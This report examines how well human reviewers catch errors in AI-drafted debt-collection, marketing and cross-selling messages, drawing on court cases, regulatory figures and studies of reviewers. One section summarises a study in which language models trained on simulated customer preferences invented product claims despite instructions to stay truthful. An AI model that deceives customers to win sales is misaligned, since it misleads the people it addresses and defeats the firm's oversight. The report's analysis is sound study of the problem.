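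Suppose the language model drafts a courteous reply to the cardholder who lost her job and offered to pay half of what she owed. The reply gives the correct balance and asks for the full payment by Friday. Every sentence might be accurate, yet the lender could still breach the rules by ignoring what she told it. A reviewer would notice the missing offer of help only if they had seen her message and knew what the lender had decided about it.

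Some facts about a customer make almost any demand for payment wrong. In England and Wales, a person with problem debts can enter a "breathing space", usually 60 days during which creditors must stop most interest, charges and enforcement. The FCA also requires firms to suspend recovery when they have reason to think a customer lacks the mental capacity to make decisions about the debt. Its 2021 guidance on vulnerability covers a much wider group, including people affected by poor health, bereavement, low savings or limited confidence with money. An otherwise good draft may reflect none of these circumstances, since the model can only respond to those included in its prompt.

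### One email, checked against the list

Consider an invented email that a US collection agency's language model drafts for a bank's former credit card customer:

> Hi Dana, your credit card balance of $1,284 is now 64 days past due. To avoid legal action, please pay by Friday. You can pay online, or reply to this email if you'd like to discuss a plan. Recoveries Team

A reviewer who knows the rules and sees only this text should catch two missing notices, one identifying the sender as a debt collector and one explaining how to opt out. She might also question the mention of legal action. If she adds the notices and approves the rest, the email looks compliant.

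The agency's records give a different picture:

- Dana paid $200 three days ago, so she owes $1,084.
- Two weeks ago, within the period the law allows, she disputed the debt in writing. The agency has not yet sent her verification, so it should not be asking for payment at all.
- The bank does not permit lawsuits over balances below $2,000, so nobody intends to take the legal action that the email threatens.
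- The email address belongs to her employer, and she has neither used it with the agency nor agreed to its use.
- The system will send the email at 8:30 p.m. in California, where the agency is based. Dana lives in New York, where it will be 11:30 p.m.

The agency also called Dana six times this week without reaching her. The email doesn't count towards the limit of seven calls, but a reviewer approving two more calls would need to know about those six. The reviewer's corrections improve the email's wording, but it still breaks the rules in five ways, and the dispute alone means it should not go out.

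Software could catch most of the five if the records are up to date, because comparing a time with a time zone, or an email address with a list of employers' domains, takes little judgement. A person is more useful for judging how Dana is likely to read the threat, or whether her dispute has merit.

The quality of these checks can affect liability in the US. A collector that breaks the FDCPA can avoid liability if it shows that the violation was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error, even though it had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid that error. This is an exception to the general rule that a firm remains liable for a message its reviewer approved. A collector whose reviewers compare each balance with the account record can argue for this defense if a wrong figure gets through. The argument would be weak if its reviewers saw only the draft, because reading the draft is not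 a procedure adapted to finding wrong balances.

### Who uses AI to contact debtors

Accounts of AI in collections come mainly from the companies that sell or use it. TrueAccord, a US collector that works largely by email and text, says it uses machine learning to choose when and how to contact people, and takes the wording from messages that its compliance staff approved in advance. Ophelos, a British company that the Swedish debt collector Intrum bought in 2023, says its software checks what customers write for signs of vulnerability so that staff can help them. Neither vendor's claim includes a rate of missed faults.

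*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines one AI caller in much more detail, at a large Chinese online lender that the paper does not name. The lender introduced the caller in 2018 to handle more cases and cut labour costs. It speaks in a recognisably synthetic voice, tells the borrower what is overdue, and usually asks for payment within two hours. The software sorts the borrower's reply into one of seven categories, such as a promise to pay, a request for more time or a claim to have paid already, and answers from a script. When it cannot classify a reply, for instance because the borrower is shouting, it ends the conversation.

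This system is closer to an approved template than to a language model that writes its own sentences, so the study is better evidence of how borrowers respond to machines than of the errors current systems make.

### The Choi experiments

Choi and colleagues had data on more than 22 million overdue cases and compared AI with human callers. They measured the money collected as a share of the overdue amount, discounting later payments at 24% a year.

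The lender almost always left cases with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) of principal outstanding to AI callers, and passed larger ones to human callers by the sixth day after the due date. Borrowers just below and just above this line are much alike, so a jump in repayment at 300 yuan is probably due to the type of caller. On the second day, when calls began, the lender had collected 4 percentage points less on cases just below the line than on those just above it. The gap grew to 9 points after about a month and was still about 5 points after a year.

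The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. AI called half of a random group of borrowers until day 5 and humans called them from day 6, while humans called the other half throughout. By day 5, the AI group had repaid 12 points less. Human callers then narrowed the gap to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely shrank over the following 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments.

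Promises may be part of the explanation. On the first call they answered, borrowers who spoke to AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

None of these figures measures compliance. A caller can collect more by explaining the debt clearly or by frightening the borrower, and both would count as success here. The human callers' better results therefore don't show whether they followed the rules more closely or were harsher than the AI callers. If a lender's AI collects less, though, managers may want it to push harder, which is a pressure to watch for because a language model can do that through its choice of words in ways that a fixed script cannot.

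The lender's practices reveal more about compliance than its repayment figures do, at least when set against US rules, which did not bind it:

- The AI called borrowers who had still not paid almost twice a day, for up to a year. That is about 14 calls a week, or twice the number above which Regulation F presumes a violation. Human staff called even more often in the first 25 days.
- If someone else answered and knew the borrower, the AI asked that person to pass on a message. In the US, a collector that did this would risk revealing the debt to a third party.
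- The AI might mention informing the borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues. A US collector generally could not lawfully carry out that threat. Choi and colleagues note that China's regulator also tightly restricts calls to these contacts.

A person who read the scripts would find the emergency contacts at once and might question the messages left with relatives. They could not tell from the scripts how often the AI called, because that is in the call log.

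The lender did use AI and people together to check whether human callers had invented promises to pay. Callers had a reason to invent them, because recording a promise let them keep a case for longer. AI identified false records, and human examiners double-checked them. Each false record cost the caller 300 yuan, against an average monthly salary of about 5,000. The check protected the lender's figures rather than its borrowers, but a lender could use a similar one to look for false threats.

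### Lawyers who signed what computers produced

Debt collectors were approving computer-produced documents in bulk long before language models existed, and court records describe how they reviewed them. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court considered letters that a US collection agency sent to a million people a year. According to Whittemore's summary of the case, also titled *Clomon v. Jackson*, a system took debtors' details from databases and printed the letters, and no employee of the agency reviewed the letters or the debtors' files. The letters carried the name of Philip Jackson, a lawyer who worked part-time for the agency and had approved the standard forms.

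The court found that the letters broke the FDCPA. Under the rule as summarised in LexPlug's *Christ Clomon v. Philip D. Jackson*, a mass-produced letter with a lawyer's signature falsely implies the lawyer's involvement if the lawyer has neither reviewed the debtor's file nor made a judgement about the debt. Lawyers call this the requirement of meaningful attorney involvement. Jackson had done what compliance staff do when they approve a template, but the court did not accept that as enough for a letter in a lawyer's name.

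A creditor can also be liable under the Act when it uses a lawyer's name in this way. The American Bankruptcy Institute illustrates this with *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002), in which a lender hired a lawyer to send letters to thousands of cardholders, and he did little more than lend his name and letterhead.

Courts later had to decide whether the same rule applied to lawsuits. Pressler & Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, sued Daniel Bock over a credit card debt of $8,021.57. According to the CFPB and FTC, the firm prepared its cases from spreadsheets of debts sent by clients. Software and support staff checked the debts for bankruptcies, deaths, bad addresses and claims too old to sue over, then filled in a standard complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. A single lawyer approved the firm's New Jersey complaints, with the draft on one screen and the client's data on another.

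According to the court's opinion in *Bock v. Pressler Pressler LLP* (2017), the lawyer had Bock's file open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints that day, approving 663 and rejecting 10. The CFPB and FTC put his usual load at 300 to 400 a day, with as many as 1,000 on some days. Even if he had worked a full eight hours on the 673 complaints, he would have averaged about 43 seconds on each.

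In its 2014 opinion in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, the court held that "a four-second scan" was not a reasonable review, though it found nothing wrong with using automation and support staff. After a dispute over whether Bock had standing to sue, Pressler tried again to escape the ruling and failed, according to *Court Rejects Debt Collectors Bid for Second Bite at the Apple* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2017).

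The lawyer compared the complaint with the client's spreadsheet, so he could catch a figure that the software had copied wrongly. If the spreadsheet was wrong, both screens showed the same wrong figure. This was the main problem with the review, and more time would not have solved it. The CFPB and FTC found nothing in the case record to show that anyone checked whether the spreadsheet gave the amounts people really owed. A bank that shows its reviewers an AI draft beside the data in the prompt would have the same problem, because the draft would match the data even when the data is out of date.

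In 2016 the CFPB took action against the same firm and one of its clients, a debt buyer. The agency found that the firm filed hundreds of thousands of lawsuits between 2009 and 2014, and that its lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each case, sometimes less than 30 seconds. The firm won most of the lawsuits by default because the people it sued did not defend themselves, so its wins were not evidence that the debts were real. According to Carlton Fields' *CFPB Sanctions Law Firm and Debt Buyer For Failing to Review Account*, only 19 of the firm's more than 300 employees were lawyers, and the CFPB worked out the review times from the firm's own software. In a parallel case against another law firm, the CFPB alleged that lawyers spent less than a minute on each complaint (Goodwin, 2015).

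The CFPB fined the firm and its named partners $1 million and the debt buyer $1.5 million. According to the CFPB's description of its order, the main remedy was to require the firm to obtain and review documents about the individual account, showing that the debt is accurate and enforceable, before suing or threatening to sue. The firm must also keep an electronic record that it does this. The same approach would suit AI drafts. A bank could require reviewers to open the account record before approving an email that gives a balance. It can check whether they did so, whereas an instruction to "review carefully" is hard to enforce.

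Narita, in *Why the Meaningful Involvement Doctrine Should Not Exist Under the FDCPA*, argues that the FDCPA bans only false claims that a message comes from a lawyer, and that courts have stretched this into a duty to review files. insideARM, a trade publication for collectors, complains that no statute or regulation contains the meaningful involvement doctrine and that its requirements are unclear. The complaint about clarity is fair, since four seconds is too short but no court in these cases said how long would be enough. Narita's objection is about what Congress wrote, and a lawyer who approved a lawsuit in four seconds would catch very little even if the law allowed it.

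### Robo-signing

Banks had the same problem in 2010, when it emerged that staff had been signing foreclosure documents without checking them. In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home, and an employee swears in an affidavit that the details of the debt are correct. The inspector general of the US housing department, HUD OIG (2012), defined "robosigning" as signing such documents automatically without reviewing them or verifying the facts.

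Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit*, a report on the inspector general's findings, describes an Ally employee who claimed to have signed up to 400 documents a day and 10,000 a month. A Bank of America manager signed 67,908 in two years, or roughly 135 each working day. HUD OIG examined 21 loans at Wells Fargo and found that employees had signed the affidavits for all of them without verifying the facts.

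Signers at Wells Fargo told their managers that they could not handle the workload, and management responded by cutting the time for processing affidavits from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. Training the signers to be more alert would not have addressed the cause, because they had already noticed the problem and reported it.

Some evidence also shows what the signers let through. Credit.com's article *Feds* reports that Chase could find documents showing what the borrower owed for only four of 36 foreclosures it had filed, and that the documents were wrong in three of those four. Thirty-six cases are too few to estimate an industry-wide fault rate, but they show that the unchecked paperwork contained serious errors. In their 2011 review, the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators found foreclosures that should not have gone ahead because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy, had legal protection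 as a member of the armed forces, or was already paying under a trial agreement. An affidavit with the right balance and a valid signature would not reveal any of these facts.

Banks' own assurances were unreliable. In October 2010, Bank of America announced that it had finished reviewing its foreclosures and found no problems, but HUD OIG notes that the bank still planned to resubmit 102,000 affidavits.

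### How far these cases apply to AI drafts

The working conditions in these cases resemble those of someone who approves AI drafts all day. The documents arrived complete, most looked normal, and the employer gained from speed. Trained lawyers and bank staff who had sworn to the facts barely read the documents they approved, even though the law required a real check. A reviewer of collections emails usually has less training and faces smaller personal consequences for a mistake, so a bank has little reason to expect more care unless it arranges the work differently.

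But the legal rule in these cases is narrower than the practical lesson. The lawyers broke the FDCPA because their signatures implied a review that had not taken place, and the bank staff had sworn to facts they did not know. An email from the "Recoveries Team" implies no such review and is not sworn, so a collector does not break this rule merely because nobody read it. That could change if an AI-written email is signed with a lawyer's name. A customer might also feel misled by an email from a named adviser who has never seen her account.

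The lawyers and bank staff handled standard forms, whereas AI drafts can contain errors in the wording as well as the data, such as a threat that nobody intended or a payment plan that the bank doesn't offer. The Pressler lawyer compared fields on two screens, which wouldn't catch errors in the wording. A reviewer of AI drafts has to check the figures against the record and read each sentence, so she needs more time per document than he did.

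The cases don't show what share of errors the signers caught, because nobody tested them with planted errors. They also can't show how common such careless approval was, because regulators and customers choose to pursue the worst firms. Experiments on how well people check AI drafts are better evidence of what an attentive reviewer would catch.

Much of the evidence against Pressler & Pressler came from its own computers, which had recorded how long each file was open. Carelessness is hard to prove without such records. In a similar New Jersey case, the court dismissed the claim as speculative because the customer could not say how many lawyers had reviewed the complaints or over what period. Software for approving AI drafts can record how long each draft was open and which account records the reviewer opened. A bank that checks these logs can find four-second reviews before they come up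 in court.

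## What a reviewer must catch in marketing and cross-selling messages

FINRA's Rule 2210 and the UK regime for financial promotions require some advertisements to be approved before any customer sees them, a stricter requirement than most collections rules impose. Advance approval works well for a single advertisement shown to everyone, but less well when a language model writes a different text for each customer. It also does little about cross-selling, where the problem is often who receives the offer.

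### Who approves a US broker's advertisement

The size of the audience largely decides which messages need approval under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*. A written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication". A registered principal, a supervisor who has passed an exam for the products concerned, must approve it before the broker uses it. A message that reaches 25 or fewer is "correspondence". The broker must have written procedures for supervising correspondence, but can review these messages after sending them and does not have to read them all.

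Some messages to large audiences also do not need advance approval. These include posts on interactive forums and messages that neither make a recommendation nor promote the broker's products or services. For example, a general commentary on the day's market needs no advance approval unless it includes a line promoting the broker's own fund.

The approver checks that the message is fair and balanced, suits its audience, and contains no false, exaggerated or promissory claims. Leaving out an important fact can also make a message misleading, and linking to that fact doesn't always fix the problem. FINRA allows links to further explanation, but not to correct a message that is misleading on its face. An approver should therefore reject "guaranteed growth" even if the next words link to a page about risk.

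Suppose a broker's language model writes 5,000 emails about one fund, with different wording for each client. Read literally, the definitions classify each email as correspondence because its text reaches only one investor. But the campaign reaches 5,000 investors, and the definitions don't specify how much two texts must differ to count as separate communications. Personalisation could remove the need for advance approval without making the campaign safer. A cautious broker would treat the emails as one retail communication, but its principal would then have to approve 5,000 texts.

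### What approved advertisements still get wrong

Brokers must file certain retail communications with FINRA, whose staff review each one. A principal has to approve a communication before the broker files it, so the results give a rare view of the faults that remain after a qualified person's review. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) gives these figures for 2023 to 2025:

| Retail communications filed | Number | Share that broke the rules |
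|---|---|---|
| After first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Before first use, all | 4,501 | 24% |
| Before first use, by brokers in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Before first use, with certain fund rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |

New brokers account for about four-fifths of the failures among communications filed before use. Without their filings, the failure rate falls from 24% to roughly 6%, so a qualified approver is not enough if the firm has little experience with the rules.

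These figures leave out the drafts that principals rejected, so they aren't detection rates. They also cover only the types of advertisement that brokers file, and a failure could be anything from a missing disclosure to a seriously misleading claim. Even so, a 10% failure rate after approval is high enough that a bank shouldn't assume an approved advertisement is sound.

FINRA's own review is slow for a short campaign. A broker usually has 10 business days to file a communication after using it, and in 2025 FINRA staff took an average of 15 business days to review such filings. A misleading advertisement could therefore run for five weeks before the broker heard from FINRA. Volume is also a problem, because a single campaign with a different text for each of 59,000 customers would contain about as many communications as FINRA reviewed in a year.

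### The changes to Rule 2210 in 2026

In July 2026 FINRA proposed to end the requirement that a principal approve every retail communication in advance. Each broker would instead write procedures specifying which categories need prior approval. It would also have to train staff, monitor messages sent without that approval, and keep evidence that it did so. The standards for content would stay the same. Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review* notes that the proposal is not in force and that any final version needs a separate filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve it.

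FINRA gives the speed and volume of AI-written messages as one reason for the change. It lists eight risk factors for brokers to consider, including the complexity of the product, the use of performance data and the qualifications of whoever prepared the message. If a language model wrote the message, FINRA suggests considering the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the model. Another factor is whether the message appears tailored to a particular audience or individual. This could lead brokers to review personalised AI messages more, though these are the hardest to review individually.

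The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT) supports the change in its *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, arguing that prior approval was designed for a countable number of pieces. Gupta, a model-risk practitioner, argues in a personal submission, also titled *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, that the choice between prior approval and risk-based supervision is the wrong debate, and that firms should have to demonstrate control over the system that produces the messages. This is a better test for bulk campaigns, but control is harder to prove than approval, which is recorded with a name and a date.

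State regulators are more cautious. NASAA (2025), the association of state and provincial securities regulators in North America, had already warned that AI systems can produce false or misleading information when firms do not properly understand and test them. According to *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026), a coalition of state regulators urged FINRA in September to watch brokers' use of AI and social media more closely. FINRA accepts that its proposal may reduce oversight of some messages, but expects no material loss of investor protection. This expectation is hard to test because FINRA does not estimate how many faults prior approval now prevents.

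The SEC has already approved a narrower change. National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns* reports that the approval, on 15 October 2026, created a new exception to the general ban on predicting investment performance. FINRA has not yet set a starting date. Brokers will be able to give projections if they have procedures to ensure that the projections are relevant to the likely finances and goals of the intended audience, and if they explain the assumptions and risks.

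This makes the reviewer's work harder, because the reviewer now also needs to know who will receive the message. The sentence "we expect this portfolio to return 8% a year" was almost always a visible fault under the old rule, but under the new one it may be acceptable for an experienced investor and a violation for a beginner.

### Approval of financial promotions in the UK

In the UK, section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 generally bans businesses from promoting investments, loans, deposits or insurance unless they are authorised firms or an authorised firm has approved the content. Most banks and lenders are authorised, so they can send their own promotions without anyone else's approval. Since February 2024, firms that approve promotions for unauthorised businesses have generally needed specific permission from the FCA.

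An authorised bank must still make its promotions clear, fair and not misleading, and comply with the Consumer Duty. Banks usually have compliance staff sign off their advertising, but each bank decides whether staff sign off every message or only the template.

Where section 21 does require approval, the approving firm must confirm that the promotion complies with the rules, which it can do only if there is a definite text to check. The FCA's rules for investment promotions reflect this by barring firms from approving a promotion to be made in a phone call or other interactive dialogue. An authorised firm therefore probably could not approve an AI sales chatbot for a start-up that lacks its own authorisation, since neither firm knows in advance what the chatbot will tell a customer.

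### What firms approve instead of each message

A firm that can't read every message can approve the template, the prompt, a list of permitted claims or a sample of messages, but each of these leaves something unchecked.

| What a person approves | What it controls | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Template | All the fixed wording | The data in the fields, and whether the offer suits the recipient |
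| Prompt | The instructions to the language model | Whether the model follows them, and every sentence it writes |
| List of permitted claims | Each factual claim by itself | Combinations, emphasis, omissions and claims that have gone out of date |
| Sample | The texts in the sample | All the other texts, especially those with rare faults |

Templates give the most certainty. FINRA's filing rules show how a firm might decide when a template needs another review. A broker that has filed a fund fact sheet need not refile it if the only changes are updated statistics, added factual descriptions of past market events, or a new colour scheme. When a language model personalises a message, it rewrites the sales argument, which is a different kind of change.

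A list of permitted claims is a compromise that lets the model vary the style but use only facts from the list. Imagine a savings account that pays 4.5%, or 1% in any month in which the customer withdraws money. The bank approves two claims, "earn 4.5%" and "take money out whenever you like". Both are true, but an email that combines them without the condition is misleading. The bank could avoid this by approving the rate and its condition as a single block of text that the model can't split.

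Approval of a prompt can also go out of date, because the same prompt may produce different messages from those the firm tested once the supplier updates the model. The firm should repeat its tests after each update, but it can do this only if the supplier announces its updates.

Sampling is the only one of the four in which a person reads what the model wrote. It works best for faults that appear in many messages, such as a missing interest rate. A fault that affects only customers with a joint mortgage may not appear in the sample unless the firm deliberately includes messages to those customers.

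### What happens when a model learns to sell

Marketing departments test different versions of an advertisement and keep the one that sells best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined whether training language models in a similar way makes them more deceptive. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and instructed both to remain truthful.

In the sales experiment, each model wrote pitches for electronics from their Amazon descriptions. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, simulated 20 customers with different biographies, each of whom chose between two pitches. El and Zou then trained the models on the pitches that most customers preferred. A second training method also taught the models to predict the customers' reasons. Finally, GPT-4o compared pitches for 1,024 new products with the original descriptions and flagged misrepresentation.

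| Model and training | Choices won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods for Llama. The 6.3% is the margin above an even split of simulated choices rather than growth in sales. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

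Even that small increase is uncertain. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two runs it found the same rate, 2.54%, before and after training, so the whole difference came from the other run. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more clearly, but with little gain in persuasiveness.

The stronger evidence comes from a second version of the experiment, which gave the simulated customers demographic profiles instead of biographies. When Llama was trained on both pitches and reasons, its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and the increase appeared in all three runs. The simulated customers chose it over the untrained model about 57% of the time. The increases in the other three combinations were smaller and within the variation between runs.

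El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This supports using simulated customers to predict which pitch people will like. It doesn't show that people liked the pitches because they were misleading, and none of the participants had to use the product afterwards. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers may know more and may punish invented claims. Bank customers might do so less than shoppers, since a buyer soon discovers that a phone case isn't silicone but may not notice for years that a loan is expensive.

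It is also unclear how many misleading sales pitches the GPT-4o check missed among the thousands it passed. Human annotators agreed with the check on 18 of 20 pitches, but that sample is too small for a reliable estimate.

The most useful result for a bank is an example in which a model wrote a pitch for a watch case. Before training, the model did not mention the material. After training, it described the case as "soft and flexible silicone", a detail missing from the product description. A reviewer could catch this only by checking the pitch against the description. The equivalent in bank marketing would be an invented claim of "no early repayment charge". The models had also been instructed to be truthful, so approving a prompt with the same instruction gives a bank little assurance that its messages will be truthful.

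Even without training a model, a bank that generates 20 versions of an email and keeps the one with the most sales may select a misleading version because it is more attractive. Reviewers should therefore check the winning version again, even if someone approved the whole batch before the test.

### Marketing at named banks, and the lack of field evidence on faults

JPMorgan Chase was an early large user of AI-written marketing. In 2019 it signed a five-year agreement with Persado, whose software chose marketing language from a database of scored words and phrases. Chase reported that click rates in trials were up to 450% higher for some advertisements. One human-written headline was "Access cash from the equity in your home". Persado's more successful version began "It's true" and invited customers to "unlock" the cash. Neither headline mentions that the customer would be taking out a loan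 secured on their home, so a reviewer would need to see the rest of the advertisement to judge either.

Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later, said in 2024 that an in-house AI tool handled most of its marketing copy and that AI had cut its marketing costs. Ally, a US online bank, has described using generative AI to help its marketing staff while keeping an employee in the process. Like the OCC's footnote about its AI-assisted framework, Ally's description leaves unclear what the employee checks. Banks publish clicks and savings because these are the results they measure, but a misleading email could also get an excellent click rate.

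Published field experiments have the same gap. In a 2019 study by Xueming Luo and colleagues, a financial company in Asia offered loan renewals by phone to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not reveal they were machines sold as well as skilled employees and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start, sales fell by about 80%. The calls followed a tight script, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors in AI-written text. It does show that disclosure can sharply reduce sales, which is a reason to insert required disclosures with software instead of leaving them to a model that the bank optimizes for sales.

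Enforcement cases over AI-written financial promotions are also hard to find, though regulators may have dealt with some without identifying them as such. FINRA holds brokers responsible for a message whether a person or AI wrote it, so it doesn't need to establish who drafted a misleading advertisement. The SEC's first "AI washing" cases, against two investment advisers in 2024, concerned false claims about the firms' use of AI, not advertisements that AI had written.

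A closer comparison is FINRA's 2024 case against M1 Finance, a broker that paid about 1,700 social media influencers to promote it. Some of their posts were misleading, and the broker had not reviewed or approved them before publication. FINRA fined it $850,000. A bank that approves only a prompt also has many texts written on its behalf that it has not read.

### Cross-selling: when the text is fine and the sale is not

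The most costly example of bad cross-selling in the UK was payment protection insurance, which banks sold alongside loans and credit cards to cover repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. Many buyers could never have made a full claim, for example because they were self-employed or already had a medical condition. Firms eventually paid more than £38 billion in compensation. Some salespeople also misled customers, but even an accurate description of the policy would not have made it suitable for someone who couldn't claim on it.

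A reviewer of cross-selling messages has to ask whether this customer should receive this offer. In the US, Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment or account, and FINRA notes that the rule also applies when AI makes the recommendation. Having a principal approve the wording does not satisfy the rule.

The customer may also have refused marketing altogether. In 2021 the UK's data protection regulator fined American Express £90,000 for sending more than four million marketing emails to customers who had opted out. American Express had classed the emails as service messages. A language model could easily cause the same problem by ending a reply about a lost card with an offer of a better one. That offer may legally turn the service message into marketing, but the reviewer might see it as just a friendly extra sentence.

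### A polite credit offer to the wrong customer

Consider an invented email that a UK bank's language model drafts for a credit card customer:

> Hi Martin, thank you for six years with us. You can now raise your credit card limit from £3,000 to £5,500. There's no fee, and you're free to say no. Your rate stays at 27.9% APR (variable). If you borrow more, you'll pay more interest and may take longer to clear your balance.

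The email is clear and friendly, gives the rate and warns about the cost. A reviewer who sees only the text has little reason to change it. Martin's accounts with the bank give more reason for concern:

| | March | May | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary received | £2,100 | £2,100 | £1,450 | £1,450 |
| Card balance | £850 | £1,600 | £2,300 | £2,850 |
| Card payment | Full balance | £150 | Minimum | Minimum, four days late |
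| Cash withdrawn on the card | £0 | £0 | £120 | £300 |
| Days overdrawn | 0 | 6 | 14 | 22 |

His pay has fallen by almost a third, his card balance is close to its limit, and he has started to borrow cash on the card. If he used the whole new limit, interest alone would be about £114 a month. FCA rules bar card issuers from offering a higher limit to a customer at risk of financial difficulties, so the bank would probably break the rules by sending this email, however well it described the offer. US rules require a card issuer to consider whether the customer can afford the minimum payments before raising a limit.

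The system may have chosen Martin because of his difficulties. A model that predicts which customers are likely to accept more credit will tend to favour people who have nearly used up their existing credit. If the prompt also includes his overdraft history, the language model might add "a little extra room before payday could help". The email would then sound even more considerate, but it would exploit the same difficulties that mean he shouldn't receive it.

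To catch this, a reviewer would need to see:

- balances, payments and overdraft use over at least the past six months, on all his accounts with the bank
- his income, and any recent change in it
- his debts to other lenders, from a credit file
- notes of his calls and messages, in case he has mentioned reduced hours, illness or bereavement
- the reason the system selected him
- the result and date of the latest affordability check, since a check from March would have missed everything that followed
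- his marketing preferences and the offers he has already received
- the help available to customers in difficulty, because the right message may be an offer of support

No employee could study all of this for each of 50,000 recipients, but software can exclude everyone who has paid late, opted out of marketing or suffered a large fall in income. People are more useful for choosing the exclusions and reviewing borderline cases, such as a customer whose income fell because she began parental leave. Reviewing the selection rule also protects more people than editing Martin's email would, because the rule applies to every recipient.

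Some faults are visible only across the whole campaign. One customer close to his credit limit may be a coincidence, but if 60% of those selected are close to their limits, compared with 15% of all cardholders, the bank is targeting people who are short of money. A reviewer who reads the emails one at a time won't see this, even with each customer's records open. To catch this, the bank should compare the selected customers with those it left out before anyone reads the drafts.

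## How often reviewers catch errors in AI drafts

People who check AI output miss many of its errors, even when they are experts and the errors are serious. In the experiment closest to a bank reviewer's work, researchers planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, and at least 65% of doctors missed each one. Neither that experiment nor the related ones on radiologists, consumers and bankers tested staff who review AI-written customer messages. Unless a bank measures how often its own reviewers catch errors, it can only estimate the rate from people doing similar work.

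### Doctors checking AI-drafted replies

Many US patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and more than 100 health systems now use language models to draft the replies. Handling these drafts is similar to the work of a bank employee who sends AI-written messages. In both cases, the model drafts a polite answer to someone's problem, and a busy professional edits it or sends it unchanged.

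Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports on a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), who asked 20 practising primary care doctors to review and edit 18 drafts. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug

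At least 65% of the doctors missed any given error, and the average doctor missed at least 2.6 of the four. Only five doctors (25%) flagged the problem in the case of the child with ketoacidosis. One doctor caught and corrected all four errors.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited a faulty draft and left the error in it. An edit is therefore not proof of careful review. A bank's reviewer can easily improve the greeting of a collections email and leave the wrong balance below it.

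In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, so their opinions would not have revealed the problem either.

Bank reviewers might do worse than these doctors, who had years of training in the subject of the messages. A knowledgeable reader could also recognise most of these errors from the patient's message and the draft. A bank reviewer could not tell that way that a minimum payment of £25 should be £52. On the other hand, the doctors may have taken less care than usual because no real patient was at risk, and bank messages often raise simpler questions than medical ones. Twenty doctors and four errors are too few for a precise detection rate, but the result is strong enough to reject the assumption that a qualified person will catch most serious errors simply by reading each draft.

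### What doctors do with drafts in daily work

Records from hospitals that use these systems look more reassuring at first. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In the studies of live systems, staff used 12% of the drafts in one and 20% in another. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, and staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 35 studies. Use was low in live pilots, and drafts almost always needed editing before they were sent.

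These doctors clearly weren't sending whatever the model wrote, but usage figures don't show how many errors they caught. A doctor who ignores a draft may have found a mistake, disliked the tone or never read it. She can also write her own reply with little extra effort, because answering the patient was already her job. An employee who approves 2,000 marketing emails can't easily write replacements, and each rejection creates more work.

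In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) examined 10,679 replies by 122 doctors in one hospital system, 52 of whom received AI drafts during the study. With the drafts, doctors spent about 22% longer reading before they began a reply. Their writing time did not change significantly, and their replies became about 18% longer. In the group that received drafts first, the median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds, which leaves little time to check a draft against a patient's records.

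Some doctors did correct the substance. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept a sentence about the patient's knee and rewrote the rest, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that she wanted to examine the elbow first. Three published examples are too few to tell how often doctors review drafts this well.

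The hospital's software also added a line to these replies by default, stating that the named doctor had reviewed and edited the message. Because the line was automatic, it was not evidence of what the doctor had checked. A bank could add a similar line to every collections email.

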